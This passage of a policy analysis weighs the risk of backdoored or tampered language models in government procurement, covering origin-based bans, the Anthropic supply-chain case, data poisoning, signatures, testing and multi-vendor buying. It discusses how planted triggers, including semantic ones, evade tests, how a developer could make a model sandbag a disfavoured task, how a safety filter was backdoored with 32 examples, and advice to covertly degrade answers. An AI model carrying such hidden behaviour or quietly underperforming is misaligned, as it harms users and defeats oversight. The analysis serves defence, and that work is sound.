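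The reasoning behind such decisions can be written as a simple rule. Suppose that p is the chance of a serious loss if a government keeps using a supplier, q is the chance of the same loss with the replacement, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of switching. Switching pays if

(p − q) × L > C.

If switching early cost $1 billion (an invented figure) and the only loss it could prevent were a $5 billion removal programme, switching would be worthwhile only if the suspect supplier were more than 20 percentage points more likely than the replacement to cause that loss. If the loss also included $45 billion of damage to government and industry (another invented figure), the gap would only have to be more than 2 points. A government can therefore sensibly exclude a supplier even if it thinks the supplier would probably never do any harm.

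In making the Huawei argument, the chairmen concede that American developers don't yet offer open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility, so C may be high. They say much less about q, the risk that the American replacement has a hidden behaviour of its own, though the rule depends on that too.

### The September advisory is about copying

The committees also rely on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of copying the abilities of American models by collecting billions of tokens of their output. The companies allegedly disguised their requests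 by sending them through resellers and proxy services.

A Chinese company copying an American model is a different threat from somebody tampering with a model that Americans will use. The agencies write that the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed the copying, let alone that it chose how the resulting models behave. The advisory is therefore evidence of commercial misconduct, not of espionage through tampering.

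The advisory's timeline also contains a mistake. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The mistake doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it shows that statements in a government advisory can be inaccurate.

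The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect someone of copying, so that the copied answers are worth less. The agencies may not have had tampering in mind, but a company that followed this advice would be running a model that works normally for most customers and worse for selected ones, without telling them. The purpose is defensive and the advice is public, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and might never find out.

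If a Chinese developer trained a model on the altered answers, American companies that downloaded it could also be exposed to any resulting defects. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the agencies don't suggest adding security flaws. Even so, an investigator who found odd behaviour in a Chinese model would have to consider an American countermeasure as a possible cause.

### What intelligence assessments cover

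The US intelligence agencies publish an annual summary of the threats they consider most important. The latest edition, released in March 2026, aims to set priorities "while also not underrating" other threats to American freedom and interests (ODNI, 2026). Kozlowskyj (2026) notes that it was the first to have a section on technological challenges, covering AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. They also observed that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts and warned about the risks of autonomous systems.

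Neither Defense One nor Kozlowskyj mentions any warning about tampered models, although both discuss what the assessment leaves out. The lack of a reported warning doesn't show that the agencies consider the risk small. Kozlowskyj points out that the assessment doesn't explicitly mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American critical infrastructure that are far better documented than any case of model tampering. The House committees' report also has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. But civilian agencies and companies planning for tampering have no public official estimate of how likely it is.

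Allied governments have said more about how tampering works than about which states might do it. In May 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance that covers poisoned training data, including how attackers can plant it by buying expired web addresses that appear in public datasets. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have protection, where appropriate, against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. The Five Eyes alliance, made up of the same four countries and Canada, warned in June 2026 that frontier models could change cyber operations within months, but that warning is less relevant here because it concerned AI as a tool for attackers and defenders.

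These documents treat tampering as an ordinary security problem that any attacker might cause. They help engineers decide what to protect, but are less useful to a minister deciding whether to buy from a particular country, because they don't estimate how likely any state is to try it.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

The first American proposals concerned DeepSeek and came soon after it released R1. CyberScoop reports that a House report recommended prohibiting federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. The House report states that the extent of data transmission to China "remains unconfirmed", but treats DeepSeek's links to the infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned operator, as serious enough to act on.

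In June 2025 a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, it would stop federal agencies from using models made by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* notes exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

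The proposals of 2026 reach further into the private sector:

| Proposal | Whom it would affect | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Procurement ban (July)** | Federal agencies and companies that serve them | The administration could consider it |
| **Bill on open models (September)** | Companies choosing between American and Chinese models | Advancing in Congress |
| **Public disclosure (November)** | American companies that use Chinese models | Officials had discussed it |
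| **House committees' exclusion rule (November)** | Federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Recommended |

A September bill in the US Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Treasury and the White House science office also discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped this would discourage the use of Chinese models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

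If the administration were confident that Chinese models contained backdoors, it would presumably want more than a notice on a website. The plan suggests that officials are weighing a possible security risk against higher costs for companies and a dispute with China.

The House committees were still recommending a general federal ban in November 2026, which implies that none was in force. Some government bodies had acted much earlier. In January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot over its handling of personal data. In February 2025, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products and web services from government systems, citing the data they collect and the risk that a foreign government could demand it.

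Privacy was a central concern in the Italian and Australian decisions. A user's data reaches DeepSeek only when the model runs on the company's servers, so blocking the chatbot addresses that concern. It does little about a contractor whose software contains a renamed copy of a Chinese model running in Virginia or Canberra. That copy could still write insecure code if somebody had tampered with it. Officials who want to protect against both dangers need rules for each, and the early bans mostly dealt with privacy, which is easier to address.

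### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The American government has also acted against a domestic developer. After a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The term normally refers to the danger that a product was compromised before it reached its user, but here the government worried that the developer itself could alter the product.

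Anthropic challenged the decision in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional because the government had used it to retaliate against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

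Both rulings can stand because the designations rested on different laws. A government might punish a company for its opinions and also have a real weakness in its supply chain. But the California court found that retaliation lay behind one designation, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the other as a neutral assessment of risk.

The majority's reasoning is sound on the narrow technical point. A company that objected to a military use of its model could, in principle, make the next version perform badly at that task, and a customer that can't examine the weights might not notice.

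But every developer of a closed model has the same ability, including those that take over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. If that ability were enough to justify designation, the government would have to designate all of them. Something else must have set Anthropic apart, and the obvious candidate is its public objections. These are weak evidence of a plan to sabotage, because a developer that wanted to hide a behaviour in a military model would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms, keep the contract and say nothing. Penalising public objections may also lead other companies to keep theirs private, which would leave officials knowing less about their suppliers.

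The ruling matters beyond this dispute because the majority accepted that a developer can endanger its own country's armed forces through its control of a model. By the same logic, an employee with enough access could too, as could a foreign service that had recruited such an employee. Replacing one American supplier with another reduces those dangers only if the new supplier is better protected.

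### How China describes the threat

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave an unusually specific account of the Chinese view in a signed article on 13 September 2026. The article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator, and listed six risks, beginning with the effect of AI on political security (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

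Chen named two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as evidence of a "disruptive upgrade" in the means of cyberattack and defence. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen worried that such models endanger China's critical infrastructure by finding software flaws and helping to write malware much faster. He did not claim that they had a hidden loyalty. Both his complaint and the American one about Zhipu's model concern what a capable model can do for a hostile user.

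Chen also listed espionage and data leaks among the risks. He heads the ministry that runs much of China's own intelligence work, so he knows the subject well, but he also has a strong reason to present China as the victim. Martin points out that the article doesn't discuss China's offensive cyber operations.

Chen's response to American technology is partly political. He criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. This argument suits China's developers, who publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. It also has some merit on security grounds, because a foreign government can examine published weights, though not the data used to train them.

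Chinese state media conclude from cases such as Claude Code's tracking that China should rely on its own technology. China already requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, which gives officials a chance to keep foreign ones out. But its armed forces seem unwilling to trust a model just because it is Chinese. IANS reports that the military project that kept its models off the internet had asked for models from four Chinese developers. The isolation may be mainly to protect secret data, but it would also limit what a compromised domestic model could do.

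The Chinese press regards American restrictions as protectionism. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts call the House inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The accusation has some basis, since the chairmen want to build up an American competitor. But it doesn't answer the security argument, because a policy can both help domestic industry and reduce a real risk.

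### Country of origin, or evidence and access?

All these decisions raise the disputed question of whether a government should judge a model by where its developer is based. The case for doing so begins with the fact that Chinese companies find it hard to refuse a request from the security services, whatever the law strictly requires. This gives Beijing leverage over Chinese developers that it lacks over American ones. An American official can therefore prefer a supplier over which Beijing lacks this leverage, without knowing whether Beijing has ever used it.

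This argument is stronger because current tests can't reliably find backdoors. A government therefore can't buy from any supplier and simply reject the models that fail. Much of the suspicion remains even when a model passes, so the buyer has to rely on what it knows about the supplier. A rule based on origin is also quick to apply. A procurement officer can look up where a company is based in minutes, while specialists might need weeks to examine one model properly, and the result could still be inconclusive.

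Matsuoka disagrees, arguing that a model's national origin is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk. Matsuoka describes an agent's behaviour as the joint result of its weights, the request, its surroundings, its memory and the software that runs it, so an assessor should look at what that software lets the model do as well as at the model's lineage and behaviour. Whether or not someone has tampered with it, a model can do little harm without access to a network or a file system, and a great deal with too much access.

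Matsuoka also grades evidence on a four-level scale, which helps to sort official claims. Level A covers attacks that researchers build under controlled conditions, and level B covers troubling behaviour in real products where nobody has established malicious intent. Level C requires a confirmed malicious product or a real compromise, and level D covers claims about capability or motive without any supporting technical observation. The experiments with planted backdoors are level A, the tests of Chinese coding models are level B, and the belief that Beijing would order a backdoor is level D. No public evidence that a state has hidden malicious behaviour in a language model's weights reaches level C.

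Officials can't ignore level D, however. An intelligence service with a motive rarely leaves technical evidence before it acts, so a defence ministry that planned only for confirmed attacks would always prepare too late. The grades are a better guide to what a government may fairly say in public than to what it should prepare for. A minister could decline to buy a Chinese model for a missile system on level D grounds, but would need much stronger evidence to accuse its developer of sabotage.

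Origin is best understood as evidence about opportunity, which is only one part of the likelihood of an attack. Suppose that an American agency is choosing between a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one. China could build a working backdoor with 90% probability in either case. It has a 90% chance of getting it into the Chinese model if it tries, but only a 10% chance with the American one. Because the Pentagon relies on the American model, however, China is five times as likely to decide to try there, with a probability of 5% instead of 1%. All these numbers are invented. The chances of a successful attack are then

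Chinese model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.81%

American model: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.45%

The Chinese model is riskier, but the gap is only 0.36 percentage points. If switching cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about $280 billion. If it cost $10 million, the threshold would be about $2.8 billion. Different guesses would change the answer, and an official who thought Beijing equally likely to target both models would find the Chinese one nine times as risky. The calculation mainly shows that a rule based on origin is easiest to justify where a failure would be disastrous and a substitute is cheap.

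An origin rule is also hard to apply to products of mixed ancestry. Composer 2 is an American product with a Chinese base model, and a Chinese model trained on Claude's output derives partly from an American one. Under a strict rule, governments would have to decide how much foreign ancestry makes a model foreign. A lax rule would exclude only the products whose makers are honest about their sources.

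Most governments can't reject every model from a country able to put pressure on its developer, because that would exclude the best American and Chinese models. The United States and China can each exclude the other's models and still have excellent ones to choose from, but a ministry in Brazil or Kenya has reason to worry about both suppliers. The Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and China's intelligence law raises a similar concern about Chinese models. The ministry has to decide which government is more likely to target it, how much access the model needs and whether it can inspect the weights. On the last point, an open-weight model from a country it distrusts may be the safer purchase.

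## Which measures would lower the risk, and at what cost?

Security controls at a developer make it harder for spies and intruders to tamper with a model, and signed files expose copies altered later. Neither measure helps when the developer itself plants the behaviour for its government. A buyer can then test the model, spread its purchases across several suppliers or choose another supplier, but these options are either unreliable or expensive.

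| Measure | Route it mainly closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Access controls and insider programmes** | Insiders and intruders | Executives, and a government working with them |
| **Records of training data** | Poisoned public or purchased data | Poison that looks harmless, and false records |
| **Signed model files** | Altered copies and swapped files | Anything done before signing |
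| **Independent testing** | Part of every route | Triggers that the testers never find |
| **Several vendors** | Compromise of a single developer | Poison in shared data, and a government with power over all the vendors |

### Controls inside the developer

A recruited engineer can do the most damage where one person acting alone can change training data or release a model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to require several people's approval before anyone alters a dataset, updates a data filter or deploys a new model. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, and logs that show who approved each release and what tests preceded it. A spy would then have to recruit or fool a colleague, and would leave more evidence. To check that nobody has weakened a filter, a developer can add known malicious examples to the data and see whether the filter still catches them.

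An insider programme adds background checks and monitoring for the staff who hold this access. Kwon and colleagues want the limits on access to cover executives too. A chief executive who can change the rules can still get around them, so the limits would work best if the company reported every exception to the board or an outside auditor.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these controls slow work down so much that companies avoid them. For example, they suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. But this could produce worse filters, and it would give more power to the few people who do understand the whole system. Close monitoring could also deter an engineer from exposing an operation that the company's management was running for a government. A developer that adds monitoring should also give staff a protected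 way to report concerns outside the company.

### Records of where training data came from

A developer that records where and when it collected each document can trace a poisoned document to its source and find other datasets that contain it. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep the web address and date of public text, a log of every later change, and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. The model's name matters because models that share a base model can pass on traits to each other through text that looks harmless.

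If dataset compilers recorded a digital fingerprint of each page, developers could also detect content that changed after an attacker bought an expired domain. But many pages change for innocent reasons, so a developer that rejected every page that no longer matched its fingerprint would lose good data too.

These records help most after an incident. They show where text came from but not whether it is safe, so poisoned text that an attacker posts on an ordinary website will still have an accurate record. A firm that sells training data could also falsify its records, and Banerjee and Aarne think researchers still need to work out how such firms could prove their data's history.

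The House committees want something similar for buyers. Smalley reports that their recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which would list an AI product's components. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a list that Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model, provided that Anysphere had filled it in honestly. A list that also covered training data would meet more resistance, since it could help competitors and people suing over copyright.

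### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a buyer check that a model file is the one its developer approved. It works in four steps:

1. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The developer uses a secret number, called the private key, to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
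3. The developer publishes the file, the signature and a matching public key.
4. The buyer calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

In RSA, a widely used method, the developer calculates the signature s from the fingerprint h, and the buyer reverses the calculation:

s = hᵈ mod N, and sᵉ mod N = h.

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The developer publishes e and N but keeps d secret. Using small values for illustration, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file with fingerprint 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the buyer's check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4. If someone alters the file so that its fingerprint becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the buyer can tell that the file has changed. Real values of N have hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out d from e and N.

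A successful signature check proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. It identifies the developer only if the buyer has the developer's real public key and nobody has stolen the private key.

The signature can't prove that the developer trained the model honestly. A developer that planted a backdoor on its government's orders would sign the file as usual, and every buyer's check would succeed. The same would happen if an insider poisoned the data before the company signed the file. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code before the company signed the update, so the malicious update carried a valid signature.

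Signatures are more useful against altered copies. Someone who compresses or fine-tunes a model can sign the new version along with the fingerprint of the original. A hospital that discovers a problem could then follow the signatures back through each company that changed the model, though it would still have to decide whether to trust those companies.

Banerjee and Aarne would extend signing to the versions that a developer saves during training, along with records of the data, settings and test results for each one. They also consider saving the model at every training step, but warn that this would probably take too much storage. A model with 5 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. If training took 100,000 steps, saving the model at every step would take a million terabytes. Auditors can't check the records by repeating the training, because the same data and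 settings don't reliably produce exactly the same weights.

A buyer that uses a model on the developer's servers never receives a file to check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly comparing the running model with the approved version, ideally through hardware that the developer's software can't override. Without a check like this, the buyer has to trust the developer about which model is running.

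Signing itself takes little effort beyond protecting the private key. It also makes testing more useful. If a laboratory publishes the fingerprint of the file it tested, any agency can confirm that it has the same file and rely on the result.

### Independent testing before purchase

Of these measures, only testing might reveal a hidden behaviour regardless of who planted it. Current tests are much better at finding triggers that are fixed phrases than triggers based on meaning, and they work best when the tester has the model's weights. A buyer can require this access in the contract, though only a large customer is likely to get it from the maker of a closed model.

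American procurement rules require less. Lawfare criticises a White House budget office memo on trustworthy AI because it lets vendors evaluate their own performance and mostly exempts existing contracts. A developer that had planted a hidden behaviour would have no reason to report it, and one that had been infiltrated might not know about it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes October guidance in which three federal bodies encourage developers to work with outside auditors. The guidance is voluntary and mostly covers the security of the environments where developers test models.

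Kwon and colleagues advise governments to invest in evaluation methods now and to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being tested. An attacker with access to a developer's training process could compromise its monitoring tools along with the model. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. This advice is especially relevant when a commercial model does the auditing, as when Lamerton and Roger used Claude Haiku to inspect training data.

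Testing delays a purchase, and the result applies only to the version tested. If a developer replaces a model after six months and an agency spends the first three testing it, the agency can use the model for only three months before the new version comes out. The agency could keep using the older version, but it would miss any improvements in the new one.

### Buying from several vendors

Kwon and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI from several vendors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the same and add that officials could use one company's model to check another's work.

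Suppose an agency uses three models, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.02³, or 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If the agency simply divides its work among them, a compromise is therefore less likely to affect all of its work than if it used one model, but more likely to affect some of it. The agency benefits most from using several models if they check one another or if it can quickly stop using one of them.

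The risks from different vendors are not fully independent, because the vendors may train on the same poisoned public text, use the same base model, or answer to the same government. Buying from several vendors therefore protects best against an insider or intruder at one company.

Cross-checking works better for code than for policy briefs. If a second model finds a security flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm it. Disagreement over a policy brief is harder to interpret, because untampered models also disagree. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a comparison of how commercial models classified bills, in which ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a bill had several goals. Treating every such difference as a sign of tampering would produce so many false alarms that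 officials would soon ignore them.

The US government was already buying from several vendors before Kwon and colleagues gave this advice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that the General Services Administration signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. The Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers that year, but has since given up some of that variety. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Hegseth moved in March 2026 to remove Anthropic from military work, while the NSA and other parts of government kept working with the company.

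### Four proposals to the American government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't pay for enough of this protection on their own, and propose four kinds of government help. One is an information-sharing centre run by the Department of Homeland Security, which developers, data centre operators and security agencies would use to warn one another about attacks, including data poisoning. Existing law may leave competitors open to antitrust claims if they share details of such attacks, so Banerjee and Aarne want the department to explicitly protect them.

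The White House called for an AI information-sharing centre in July 2025, but Banerjee and Aarne object that its plan was for industries that use AI and left out the companies that develop it. In February 2026, talks were still under way and Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) didn't know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from IT-ISAC, a centre for the technology industry, argues for using the centres that already exist.

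A narrower arrangement came sooner. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help AI companies and essential services find and repair software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House announced the resulting group on 15 July. The group shares information about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. This could help repair bugs planted by a compromised coding agent, but developers wouldn't learn from it who is trying to poison their data.

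Both efforts depend on companies volunteering information. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration relies heavily on collaboration under a 2015 information-sharing law. That law was close to expiring on 12 November, when the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage reports of AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, which has been working on the information-sharing centre, was missing from public discussion of the task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

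A second proposal is for red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' networks, and specialist companies would try to poison models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in American military networks. They suggest starting with one or two volunteer companies and possibly making participation compulsory in the third year for large federal contractors or developers designated as critical infrastructure. A campaign for that designation was under way by August 2026, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

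The teams would attack replicas, since poisoning a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test pre-training poisoning realistically, because an exercise would have to follow the poison through every later stage of training. They also want the results classified, so an exercise could take place without the public knowing.

The remaining two proposals would take longer to produce results. NIST would write voluntary security standards for three levels of attacker, RAND's OC3, OC4 and OC5. Government research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing developers' infrastructure and controlling models in use.

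Federal bodies have published guidance on parts of the first proposal. Besides the October document on test environments, the NSA has issued joint guidance on AI supply chains that covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Neither document is the three-level standard that Banerjee and Aarne describe. For research, they want to build on TrojAI, which predates their proposal.

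### When testing gives a government too much access

A government that tests models needs access to them, and could misuse that access. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the executive branch has good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a company's chief executive, but none to check for loyalty to itself. The executive branch also has power over developers through contracts, chip export licences and antitrust cases, so a company might adjust its model to please the government without being told to.

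Under the June executive order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The access is meant for assessing the models' hacking ability, and nobody has shown that officials have used it to change a model. But developers can still alter a model during that period, so an official could ask them to change its behaviour.

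A developer can reduce some of this danger by signing the model before the government sees it and giving the testers a separate copy that they can't put back into service. If the fingerprint of the released version differs from that of the signed one, the developer has to explain why. This would stop a tester from secretly swapping the file, but not an official from persuading the developer to change it. Red-team exercises carry a similar risk, because an intelligence agency that learns how to break into a domestic developer could use the knowledge later.

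The foundation proposes that Congress give the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body outside the president's control. It thinks developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who asked for a backdoor that the evaluators would find it. Developers can't yet rely on that argument, since auditors can't reliably find such behaviour. Independent testing would still help, because an official would have to hide the request from an organisation with no reason to cooperate.

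Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check. The law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the NSA's benchmarks under the order as classified. Hiding test questions makes sense because an attacker who knew them could train a model to pass. But a developer can't challenge a false alarm from a secret test, and a foreign government has no basis for trusting a pass. Testers could publish their methods and error rates, as TrojAI did, and keep only the current questions secret.

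### One agency buys a coding model

A hypothetical purchase shows how banning models by origin compares with testing all of them. Suppose a welfare agency wants a coding model for two years. A Chinese open-weight model running on the agency's own servers would cost $1 million, and an American closed model would cost $4 million. In the earlier comparison of two such models, the invented chance of a successful attack was 0.81% for the Chinese model and 0.45% for the American one. Suppose also that a test costs $500,000 and catches half of the backdoors a state might plant.

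| Policy | What the agency buys | Cost | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | Chinese model, untested | $1 million | 0.81% |
| **Ban by origin** | American model, untested | $4 million | 0.45% |
| **Test all models** | Chinese model, tested | $1.5 million | 0.41% |
| **Ban and test** | American model, tested | $4.5 million | 0.23% |

On these figures, testing is slightly safer than a ban and costs $2.5 million less, but this depends on how good the test is. To make the Chinese model as safe as the untested American one, the test would have to catch 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.81, or about 44%, of such backdoors. No published result shows that tests can do this for triggers based on meaning, so an agency that relied on testing alone might take more risk than it realised.

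A ban has a different weakness, because it gives the agency no reason to test the American model. Testing that model would lower the chance of a successful attack by about 0.23 percentage points for $500,000, so it is worthwhile if an attack would cost more than about $220 million. Choosing the tested American model over the tested Chinese one costs another $3 million and lowers the chance by 0.18 points, so it is worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about $1.7 billion. Testing alone would probably be enough for the agency's public website. For the system that pays millions of people, it might be worth both testing and choosing the American model.

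The American developer may refuse to let testers examine the weights. If the test then caught only 10% of backdoors, it would be worth $500,000 only if an attack would cost more than about $1.1 billion. Sharing the test would help more than negotiating a lower price. Ten agencies that used the same signed version could rely on one result and pay $50,000 each instead of $500,000.

Giving up a cheap open-weight model would cost an agency the $3 million difference in price, and a ban would impose a similar cost on every agency that wanted one. These models may not stay available anyway. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. An agency that had already downloaded a model could keep running it but might not get the next version.

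A ban could also miss an American company's coding tool built on an undisclosed Chinese model. The agency could test the tool whatever its origin, but it would have to insist on testing the version it was going to use, including the company's changes to the weights.
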